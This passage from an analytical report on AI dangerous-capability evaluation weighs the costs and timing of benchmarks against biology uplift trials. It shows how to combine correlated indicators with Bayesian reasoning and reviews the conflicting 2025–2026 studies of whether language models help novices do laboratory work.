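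| | Anthropic's data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| METR as analyst | 1.9 times on the index | 1.4 times with all developers' models included |
| Another analyst | Not possible for the redacted evidence | Epoch AI's own tests of released models |

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, which would make the lower-left combination possible. That combination would protect against METR's mistakes, but not against errors in the records that every evaluator received.

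Epoch AI's tests could reveal those errors for released models. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year, and Anthropic's internal scores now rise by 28.5, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the company's scores are always five points above Epoch AI's for the same models, the gap doesn't affect the measured pace. If the gap grew from two points to eight during the year, six of the 28.5 points came from the scoring, and the remaining 22.5 are 1.5 times the earlier pace.

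Unreleased models, which provide much of the evidence for the acceleration, need a different check. Evaluators could record Anthropic's score for each one and rerun the same benchmarks after its release, but some models are never released. Evaluators could check the scores faster by running a few benchmarks on the unreleased model themselves. According to Reuters, Anthropic granted METR employee-level access to its models in October, so METR may be able to do this in its next assessment.

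## What a diverse set costs and when to run each part

Adding methods and checking them for shared causes of failure both take money and skilled people. Few evaluators can afford every method at once, so most have to decide which to add first and how often to repeat each one.

### Prices of trials and benchmarks

The best price comparison comes from biology, where researchers have built benchmarks and also run a large trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research group Active Site ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It tested whether language models help novices with laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus, and found no significant difference in how many completed the core tasks. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, compared its price with those of two benchmarks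 in an essay for METR.

| Instrument | Price |
|---|---|
| Active Site trial with 153 novices | $1.9 million, and a team of four for over a year |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting virology experiments | About $0.4 million |
| LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills | $2.9 million |
| Human completion times for fifty 32-hour tasks, with two people per task | 3,200 hours of specialists' work, probably over $1 million |

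The last row covers only the human times that a time-horizon benchmark needs. Writing and checking the tasks would cost extra.

The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, so each hour of their work cost about $84, including laboratory and staff. Righetti adds that most of the costs are fixed, and that letting participants use another AI model is easy once the organizers have recruited them.

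Reusing a benchmark is much cheaper than building one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median price of running one agent through a group of well-known benchmarks at about $800. With expensive models, a single run of one benchmark, GAIA, can cost up to $2,829. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the total cost of benchmarking is rising even though the price of running a model of a given ability is falling. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new models would cost millions of dollars a year.

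Most published cost figures also cover only one attempt per task. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one project spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once each, and eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000.

### Cheaper runs and what they lose

Evaluators can cut these bills by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of them. Scores on the smaller sets still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even when the agents used unfamiliar software. They were much worse at predicting each agent's score on the full benchmark.

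A reduced task set suits a leaderboard better than a warning indicator, which has to compare a score with a fixed alarm level. The filter also drops the tasks that almost no agent can do, where a sudden gain in ability would be easiest to see. A reduced set can still be a first screen. If a new model ranks below one that scored safely on the full benchmark, evaluators can probably put off the full run. If it ranks above, they should run every task. Ndzomga likewise reserves full runs for new benchmarks, drift checks and major jumps in capability.

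*EarlyEval* (2026) predicts during an attempt whether the agent will succeed and stops the attempt when the prediction is confident enough. This preserved both success rates and rankings in tests on three benchmarks. But the predictor learns from earlier agents, so a new model that can recover from a bad start in an unfamiliar way could be wrongly scored as failing.

Hugging Face recommends that evaluators publish complete records of their runs so that others don't pay for the same test again. Three institutes that share one run each pay a third of the price, but any weak prompting or scoring error in it affects all three reports, so they count as one measurement. The institutes could instead share the task set and the routine runs, then each spend part of the savings on eliciting the model's abilities in its own way.

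### How saturation raises the yearly price

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can no longer tell them apart. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat benchmarks as equipment that wears out. In their model, each question contributes

value of a question = *φ*(difficulty − ability of the leading models) × (1 − exposure)

*φ* is largest when the difference is zero, so a question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question is to developers or models. As models improve, evaluators have to replace old questions with harder ones, which few people can write.

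Esposito and Zhang assume, but do not show, that the price of a question rises more and more steeply with its difficulty. They base this on a pay premium for the most skilled evaluators on one hiring platform. They also argue that companies underinvest in benchmarks because much of the benefit goes to others, which is a reason for governments to fund benchmarks.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, and more often in older ones. Benchmarks with private questions did not last noticeably longer, though only four of the 60 were private. Expert-curated benchmarks held up better.

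Righetti argues that benchmarks lose much of their price advantage because they are useful only briefly. In biology, they served mainly to show that models were still worse than experts, and models beat most such benchmarks within months. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The table spreads the price of each benchmark over its useful life, assuming that a replacement costs the same.

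| Useful life | Virology test, per year | LAB-Bench, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $0.13 million | $1.0 million |
| 1 year | $0.4 million | $2.9 million |
| 6 months | $0.8 million | $5.8 million |
| 3 months | $1.6 million | $11.6 million |

Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million. LAB-Bench would cost more than that a year if it lasted less than about nine months, and the virology test would if it lasted less than six weeks. The virology test is therefore cheaper than a trial under almost any assumption, but not by the factor of thousands you would get from comparing the prices of single runs.

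### What delay costs

Active Site finished collecting data for its trial on August 22, 2025, and published the results on February 18, 2026, almost six months later. If AI abilities double every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found for time horizons, they grew about threefold in that time.

That rate comes mostly from software tasks, not biology. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, with different time horizons, but nobody has shown that help with laboratory work grows at the same pace. At the older doubling time of seven months, the gap would be 1.8-fold.

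Most of the work in the trial used models that were available in June, because participants got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last four days.

Delay also forces evaluators to set the alarm level further below the critical level. Suppose trials take place every six months, results take six months to appear and safeguards take three. If the measured quantity doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 18-fold in those 15 months, so the alarm level has to be an eighteenth of the critical level. A benchmark run every two months, with two weeks of testing and three months for safeguards, needs an alarm level at about a third of the critical level. The trial's alarm would therefore go off much earlier and lead to more precautions before they are needed.

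Faster analysis can help more than extra trials. With a trial every six months and six months of analysis, the newest published data are between six and 12 months old. Doubling the number of trials lowers the maximum age to nine months. Cutting the analysis to two months instead makes the data two to eight months old and probably costs much less.

### Costs outside the budget

Righetti considers skilled staff, especially people who can run a large study day to day, a tighter limit than money. Staff have to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval, recruit participants, and later read hundreds of pages of chat to find where a model gave wrong advice. METR's benchmark is also limited by staff time. Its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but the work takes a week or two because staff have to repair broken tasks and check suspicious successes by hand.

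A small pool of specialists also makes methods less independent. Righetti worked on the Active Site trial and works at METR, which runs benchmarks and developer trials. If governments and companies pool their money to build a few expert teams, as Righetti suggests, they will get better trials, but those teams' assumptions will affect more of the evidence. Funders can become a shared influence too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the Active Site trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

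Each added indicator produces its own false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of a false alarm per quarter, going from three independent indicators to five raises the expected number of quarters with at least one false alarm from about 1.1 to 1.6 a year. If alarms in the same quarter are investigated together, that adds about half an investigation a year. This is little work if an investigation takes two people a fortnight, but it uses the same scarce staff as the other investigations.

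Changing methods also makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. METR reported that correcting a mistake in its time-horizon analysis lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. That equals about five weeks of progress at the current rate, and anyone who compared an old estimate with a corrected one would have seen a false slowdown. METR could recalculate the old results from stored data. An organizer who changes a trial's task cannot do this and has to run both tasks once with the same models to connect the two sets of results.

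More results also give people more chances to pick a convenient one. Suppose a danger has arrived and each method independently misses it 30% of the time. A company with one method has a 30% chance of getting a reassuring result. With five methods, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one, which it could quote while calling the others preliminary. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the alarm rule and the analysis plan before they see any results. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance and kept the analysts from knowing who had used AI, which left less room to pick a convenient result.

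A new method can also take effort away from the best existing one. Before a release, a benchmark may be the only evidence that arrives in time. If the benchmark's staff move to a trial and nobody improves the prompting, the release decision gets worse, whatever the trial shows months later. Cutting pay can do similar damage, as METR (2026) suspects it did in its second developer trial.

### What the next dollar buys

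Take again the developer with three benchmarks that each miss 20% of dangerous developments, 15 points of it because of one shared cause. Together they miss 15.0% when one signal is enough to act. The developer could buy a fourth benchmark of the same kind at the price of the virology test, or a trial at Active Site's price. Suppose the trial misses 30% of dangers, and 3 of those points have a cause that also silences the benchmarks. Then

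three benchmarks and the trial all miss: 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.278 + 0.85 × 0.059³ × 0.278 = 6.3%

| Purchase | Price | Joint miss rate afterward | Reduction per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth benchmark | $0.4 million | 15.0% (down by less than 0.02 points) | 0.04 points |
| Uplift trial | $1.9 million | 6.3% (down by 8.7 points) | 4.6 points |

The trial buys over 100 times as much protection per dollar, though the miss rates are invented.

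A ratio like this can mislead if the developer can use someone else's benchmark. Ndzomga gives a median of $163 for running 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. At that price, a fourth benchmark would look like better value per dollar than the trial. But further benchmarks could lower the joint miss rate by at most 0.02 points in total, because the shared cause would stop them all from giving a warning. The developer should therefore check how much each option could lower the joint miss rate in total before comparing prices.

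The trial's advantage also disappears if the developer has to decide before the results arrive. The developer may then do best to spend its money on reducing the shared cause, for example by paying a second team to try different prompts.

### When more of the same method is better

Adding a benchmark is a better use of money than adding a trial when the benchmarks share few causes of error. If each benchmark still misses 20% of dangers, but a shared cause accounts for less than about 2.5 of those 20 percentage points, a fourth benchmark lowers the joint miss rate more per dollar than a trial whose misses are unrelated to the benchmarks' misses. The developer would need evidence that the shared cause is this small, such as benchmarks from separate teams that had erred at different times.

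Repeating a test is also worthwhile when chance is the main source of error. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on one attempt in ten. A single run will show a success 10% of the time, while eight runs will show at least one 57% of the time. Because a criminal can keep trying, the eight runs better reflect the real danger. The project that Hugging Face describes has paused tests of new models to work on reliability, which shows the tradeoff between repetition and coverage.

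A trial that is too small is a similar case. The Active Site organizers expected 18.8% of the people without AI to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 630 participants, about four times as many as the trial had. A larger trial or a better outcome measure would fix this, but adding a weak second method would not. Hong and colleagues suggest recording each step that participants complete, which gives more information without more recruits.

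Adding benchmarks helps detect whether progress has sped up. In simulations by Epoch AI, its index of many benchmarks reliably detected a twofold speedup within two to three months. Pooling benchmarks averages out their individual quirks but not a bias they all share.

### A rhythm for the whole set

Righetti drew five lessons from the Active Site trial:

1. Careful long trials don't fit companies' release schedules, so evaluators should run them separately, about every six months.
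2. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, so funders should help build dedicated teams.
3. Many dangers need trials that are much harder to run, such as ones with teams of experts, and researchers should start piloting those now.
4. Trials can overstate or understate the effect of AI in real use, so policymakers should still consider other evidence.
5. Developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

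Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The Active Site trial took eight weeks to run, during which companies launched four new leading models, so a trial for every release is impractical. Benchmarks can cover each release, and a trial of several models at once can check whether the benchmark scores still mean what evaluators think they mean.

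| Method | When to run it | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | At every model release | Results arrive before the release decision |
| Uplift trials | About twice a year, with several models | They check the benchmarks against what people achieve |
| Expert elicitation | Monthly, before new benchmark scores come out | Experts cannot copy scores they have not seen |
| Usage data and incident reports | Continuously, with totals on fixed dates | Use and harms do not follow the release schedule |

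The monthly panel and the fixed dates extend Righetti's proposal. Fixed dates stop a company from choosing a flattering week for its totals.

Suppose the last trial included models that scored up to 60 on a benchmark and found little uplift. If a new model scores 62, the trial is still a reasonable guide. If it scores 80, it is outside the range the trial tested, and evaluators should start the next trial early. This works only while the benchmark can measure improvement above 80, so the budget needs to cover harder questions as well as trials.

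Evaluators who need faster evidence could use shorter trials. Each participant in METR's fixed-task pilot did eight hours of active work, compared with about 148 in the biology trial. However, a day is too short to test skills that take weeks to learn. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial in which organizers keep recruiting people and give them each new model as it comes out. Results would be more current, but few people would have used any one model.

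If safeguards are ready in advance, an alarm doesn't have to give as much warning. For a benchmark run every two months, not having to wait three months for installation would let evaluators raise the alarm level from about a third of the critical level to about three-fifths. But developers may pay for safeguards they never need. Righetti thinks using the safeguards early partly offsets this expense, since developers can learn from customers' complaints and block fewer legitimate scientific questions.

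This schedule depends on the developer being able to reverse a release, at least in part. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a trial later finds a danger. Righetti accepts a few months of higher risk in the meantime if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails when the possible harm is too great to tolerate until the next trial, or when the wait is too long. With six months between trials and six months of analysis, results for a model released just after one trial began would arrive about 14 months after its release.

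It also fails when anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because the developer cannot take back the copies or stop users from removing safeguards. The trial then has to come before the developer publishes the weights. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers, run the trial, and publish the weights after seeing the results. That would delay publication by at least the eight weeks of a trial like Active Site's, plus the time for analysis.

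## Reading indicators that agree or disagree

Several indicators can report on the same danger, and someone then has to decide how far their combined results should change a decision. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a dangerous capability has arrived at 10%, which is odds of one to nine. An indicator then signals, and its signal is four times as likely when the capability has arrived as when it has not. By Bayes' rule the odds become four to nine, a probability of 31%. If indicator B, equally strong, signals after indicator A, then

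odds after both = prior odds × strength of A's signal × strength of B's signal once A has signaled

If the two err independently, B's signal also multiplies the odds by four, bringing them to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. If B repeats A, perhaps because both use the same scores, B was certain to signal once A had, so its signal adds no evidence and the probability stays at 31%.

Most pairs of indicators fall between these extremes. Suppose each one signals 80% of the time when the capability has arrived and 20% of the time when it has not, and their errors have the same correlation in both cases. Starting from 10%, the regulator should then believe:

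| Correlation | Danger, after both signal | Danger, after both stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 31% | 2.7% |

When indicators are correlated, their agreement is weaker evidence of safety as well as of danger. After two quiet readings, the remaining risk is about four times as high if the indicators are copies of each other as it is if they are independent.

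When one of these indicators signals danger and the other does not, the results cancel and the regulator's probability of danger returns to 10%. This happens only because the indicators are equally good at detecting danger and at avoiding false alarms. Suppose the one that does not signal is instead a small trial that detects 40% of dangers and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Its negative result favors safety by only 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6 to one, which leaves the probability of danger at 22%. Treating the conflict as a tie would therefore overstate the trial's evidence for safety.

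### How epidemiologists compare unlike studies

Researchers who study the causes of disease often cannot run the ideal experiment, so they compare several imperfect ones. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) set out minimum criteria for doing this well. The approaches must address the same causal question, and their main errors must be unrelated. Researchers should allow for how long, and at what age, people are exposed to the suspected cause in each approach. They should also name each approach's main errors and, where they can, the direction in which each error shifts the result. Ideally, some of the errors shift it in opposite directions.

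Applying several statistical techniques to one dataset doesn't meet these criteria, because errors in the measurements affect every technique. Scoring the same benchmark runs in three ways doesn't meet them either, for the same reason. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers mostly plan triangulation, choosing complementary approaches before they have results.

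Lawlor and colleagues use studies of blood pressure and heart disease to show why the expected direction of each method's bias should be stated. Long-term observational studies probably exaggerated the benefit of lower pressure, because heavier people tend to have both higher pressure and more heart disease. The drug trials probably exaggerated it too, because the drugs lowered two blood pressure readings and the analysts attributed the combined effect to one. Genetic studies, which look at people who inherit slightly lower pressure, seemed to have little bias. They should therefore have shown the smallest benefit, but they showed the largest.

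The results differed because the studies covered different lengths of time. The drug trials had lowered people's blood pressure for about five years on average, the follow-up studies covered about 13 years, and the genetic studies compared people whose blood pressure had differed all their lives. Once the researchers allowed for this, the results broadly agreed. If they had not written down expected directions, they could have blamed the mismatch on bias and stopped looking.

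For AI and biology, a team might expect a benchmark to overstate what novices gain, since experts write its questions, and a short trial to understate it, since the participants are still learning to use the tool. Stating this in advance gives each combination of results a meaning:

| Benchmark | Novice trial | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Uplift | The danger is well supported, because the trial's expected error would have hidden it |
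| High | No uplift | The truth could be anywhere between, so the team has to find out which error is at work |
| Low | No uplift | Reassuring, mainly because of the benchmark, since a short trial could easily miss an effect |
| Low | Uplift | Neither expected error explains this, so the audit is wrong somewhere, perhaps about how well the team prompted the model |

### When varied evidence confirms less

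In philosophy, the variety-of-evidence thesis is the claim that varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than more evidence of the same kind. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) proved in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis can fail when nobody knows whether the instruments work.

In their model an instrument is reliable with probability *r* and otherwise broken. A reliable instrument always reports correctly. A broken one ignores the world and gives a positive report at random with probability *a*. Two positive reports about the same fact then support the hypothesis more when they come from one instrument than when they come from two independent ones, provided that

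(1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*) > ½

The left side is the chance that an instrument is broken and gives a negative report. In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, *r* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.2, so the left side is 0.64. Two positive reports from the same instrument raise the probability to 80%, and two from different instruments raise it to 77%. A broken instrument seldom gives two positive reports in a row when *a* is 0.2, so two from the same instrument are evidence that it works.

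The result depends on broken instruments giving random answers. Claveau (2013) objected that unreliable sources are more often biased, and that a biased source will be wrong in the same direction next time. If the broken instrument in the example always repeats its first answer, a second report from it adds nothing, and the probability of the hypothesis stays at the 65% it reached after one report. Two independent instruments still raise it to 77%.

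Claveau and Grenier extended this model in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. They found that fully independent sources always give more support than a fully shared one, but making shared sources slightly more independent can lower the support, even when the sources are probably reliable. They also found that a second positive report from the same source can lower support for the hypothesis. Suppose a laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable and, if it is not, a one-in-three chance of always reporting positive. It runs two different tests, each of which should come out positive a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The first positive raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%, but the second lowers it to 67%, because a reliable laboratory would rarely get both. If the second positive had come from an independent laboratory, it would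 have raised the probability to 93%.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that varying the evidence is a good rule of thumb with exceptions. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, reach a similar view with a different model. In it, a source tends to report positive results, as a study paid for by a drug company might, but its reports still depend on whether the hypothesis is true. Repeating such a study can provide better evidence than running a different one if the biased study is better at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

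These exceptions matter little for false reassurance, the most dangerous mistake with AI indicators. If the hypothesis is that a model is safe, a quiet reading counts as a positive report. A capability test that has gone wrong through weak prompting usually gives a quiet reading, so *a* is high. Once *a* exceeds one half, the condition above can't hold for any value of *r*, and different instruments are better even in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Weak prompting also gives the same low score every time, as assumed in Claveau's version.

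The exceptions matter more for alarms from a new and doubtful instrument. If a trial with a new design reports uplift, and a faulty design would be unlikely to report uplift twice, repeating the trial may be more useful than commissioning a different study. The proofs also compare reports of equal strength, so they give no reason to prefer a weak method just because it is unusual.

### Three measurements of AI help in biology

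Between early 2025 and November 2026, researchers used several methods to test whether AI could help untrained people do the laboratory work involved in making a biological weapon. The results conflicted, much as those of METR's programming benchmark and developer trial had.

In the first results, from a benchmark, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Each question lists four to ten statements and gives credit only for marking all the correct ones. A high score shows that the model can supply the knowledge an expert would need when asked an expert's question.

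The Active Site trial tested whether that knowledge reaches people doing lab work. Hong and colleagues assigned 77 novices to work with the internet and the leading AI models, with the developers' biology filters switched off, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Participants received goals but no protocols, had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The main question was whether a participant could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

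Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so the trial gave no sign that AI raised the completion rate. The single tasks looked different:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

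The rates come from Active Site's own summary. None of the differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

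An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had pointed the other way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least that well about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear.

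The third large measurement agreed with the benchmark. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted, and AI models working alone often beat the assisted novices. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

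This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Virology Capabilities Test was one of the eight sets of problems in the study, and the test's lead author, Jasper Götting, co-authored the study. Both measurements also assess only written answers. If a correct answer is not enough to get an experiment to work, both will overstate the danger. The computer-based study can therefore confirm the benchmark's findings about knowledge but not its relevance to the laboratory. The study was not fully randomized either, because its ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it.

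### What forecasters expected

Before the laboratory trial reported, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts for completing the core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
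| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates. Virologists did worst, mainly because they thought the work would be much easier for novices than it was. They were less wrong about AI's effect: their medians imply that AI would raise success by about a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The groups are small, and the differences between them could be chance. Even so, superforecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores the most but overestimated its help in a laboratory, so someone choosing a panel should not assume that its errors on one kind of question will run in the same direction on another.

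After seeing the trial results, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together. This partly reflects what the forecasters learned from the trial, but they had also seen one another's answers, so the narrower range overstates how much they agreed independently.

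The trial justified only a modest revision of their views. Nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. With the total fixed at nine, that split had about a 25% chance if AI made no difference, 11% if AI doubled the odds of success and 4% if it tripled them. The result therefore favors no effect over a doubling by about 2.4 to one and over a tripling by about six to one. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should have ended at about 30% for the doubling. Anyone who took the trial as proof that AI does not help novices was overstating the result.

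### Four explanations for the conflict

Researchers offered four main reasons why a model could beat virologists on paper and still leave novices no better off in the laboratory. Each one implies something that people could check:

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Novices lack hands-on skill | People with a correct plan still fail at the bench, whichever model they use |
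| Novices use AI badly | The model alone does better than people using it, and practice or better questions help |
| The AI gave wrong advice | People acted on errors in its answers, and models without those errors help more |
| The sample was too small | Estimates are imprecise, and a larger trial finds a difference |

The explanations matter because they have different implications for newer models. If hands-on skill is the barrier, a better model changes little and the trial remains reassuring. If wrong advice was the barrier, the trial is no longer reassuring once a model stops making those mistakes.

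When the trial came out, the evidence was mixed. The sample was too small to detect a doubling reliably. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that people needed to see the work done. But 55% of the novices without AI managed cell culture, which depends heavily on technique, so lack of skill was less of an obstacle than experts had assumed. Participants may have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and in the computer-based study the models often beat the people they were assisting. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues also reported that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, but their data seemed to show that most participants ended up with the right ones.

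### What the notebooks showed

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They concentrated on DNA assembly, the only task on which the AI group had done worse. Before starting laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list of 17 and pick a suitable method for joining them. Neither choice requires manual skill, so a model should be able to help with both.

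Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Since only 12 of them went on to succeed, hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces at once, with the right ones among them, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted by what each person actually did in their last attempt. Their figures divide the 77 people in the AI group like this:

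| Outcome of the DNA assembly task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 17 of the 65 people who failed had a plan that could have worked. Among everyone with such a plan, 12 of 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 25% to 60%. The 41% may also overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who chose a workable plan may have been more capable than the rest.

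The recount shows that hands-on skill was not the only barrier, and probably not the largest one on this task. It distinguishes less clearly between wrong advice from the models and poor use of them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models also performed much worse on badly written questions. When a novice got a wrong answer to a vague question, both problems contributed. The distinction hardly matters for a warning indicator, because newer models reduce both problems.

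If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed DNA assembly instead of 12. A third of the 12 completed all the core tasks. At the same rate, about eight of the 25 would have done so, which is 11% of the 77, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This rough upper estimate is still well below the 27% that the forecasters had expected. Even with better advice, most novices would probably not have completed the core tasks within eight weeks.

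The explanation calls for some caution because SecureBio staff, including Götting, also worked on the computer-based study. One organization therefore helped produce both a measurement that conflicted with the trial and the later analysis that explained the conflict. This is less worrying than if the explanation rested on opinion, because the notebooks are physical evidence that others can recount. A recount for the internet group would test the explanation further. If people without AI chose the wrong pieces just as often, bad advice would explain why AI failed to help, but it would not have left people worse off than a search engine. A recount would not fix the small sample, since it adds no participants.

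### What to do when indicators conflict

Results from unlike methods are useful because their biases differ, and an average discards that difference. Lawlor and colleagues explain that researchers can pool studies when they believe all of them estimate the same effect without bias. In biology, the computer-based study found a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, while in the laboratory people with AI completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as people without it. The geometric mean of the two is 1.8, which describes neither setting. The better account is that AI helped a great deal with written problems and little with the whole job, partly because its written help was often wrong on a step that decided the outcome.

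Before looking for an error, the team should check whether the methods measured the same thing. The benchmark measured a model's knowledge, the computer-based study measured what novices could work out with it, and the laboratory trial measured what they could do in eight weeks. A person with bad intentions might have a year instead. As with blood pressure, differences in the length of exposure may explain part of a conflict even if no one made a mistake.

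Next the team should list the remaining explanations, write down what each one predicts, and run the easiest test that can distinguish between them. In biology that test was a recount that needed no new participants. The notebooks existed when the trial ended in August 2025, but the recount appeared more than 14 months later, when the models it covered were long out of date. Organizers of the next trial could set aside staff to compare notebooks with transcripts before publishing. They could also divide the work into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous segment, as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest. A participant who chose the wrong DNA would then receive the right pieces for the laboratory stage, and the trial would show how much of the failure was due to a lack of laboratory skill.

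The outcome should then change the audit. The biology case adds conditions that were missing from the entry for uplift trials:

| Condition | If false, tends toward | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers record what people did, not only what they asked for | Either, because they blame the wrong cause | Notebooks and request forms disagree |
| Current models still make the mistakes that held participants back | Miss | A new model answers participants' saved questions correctly |

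Evaluators can also use the second condition as an indicator between trials. They can put the saved questions, including the badly worded ones, to every new model and count the correct answers. This takes about as much effort as running a benchmark, but it avoids one of the benchmark's main errors because novices wrote the questions while doing the work. A jump in the score would be a reason to bring the next trial forward.

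All of this takes months, and the people responsible need to know what to do in the meantime. They should keep a precaution as long as

probability of danger > cost of the precaution ÷ harm it would prevent

The regulator in the earlier example starts with a 10% probability of danger, meaning that AI at least doubles novices' odds of success. If the benchmark result favors danger by four to one and the trial result counts against it by 2.4 to one, the probability rises to 16%. A precaution that costs a twentieth of the harm it prevents is worth keeping whenever the probability exceeds 5%, so the trial would have had to count against danger by more than eight to one to justify dropping it. For a frequent and minor harm, where the precaution costs half as much as the harm it prevents, the threshold is 50%, and the same evidence would not justify keeping the precaution.

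As with the alarm rule, the team has to set these numbers before the results arrive. It should also set a deadline for resolving the conflict, so that a temporary precaution does not become permanent by neglect. Luca Righetti, in the essay on the trial for METR (2026), likewise suggests that companies think in advance about which results would make them turn on safeguards.

The forecasters' survey shows one way to prepare. Parry and colleagues asked respondents how their estimates would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it completed the core tasks. The median estimated probability of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of all participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. An organization could decide now what it would do after each of these results. It should ask the question again first, because the forecasters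 expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and they answered before anyone had shown how many of the 2025 failures began with the wrong pieces of DNA.
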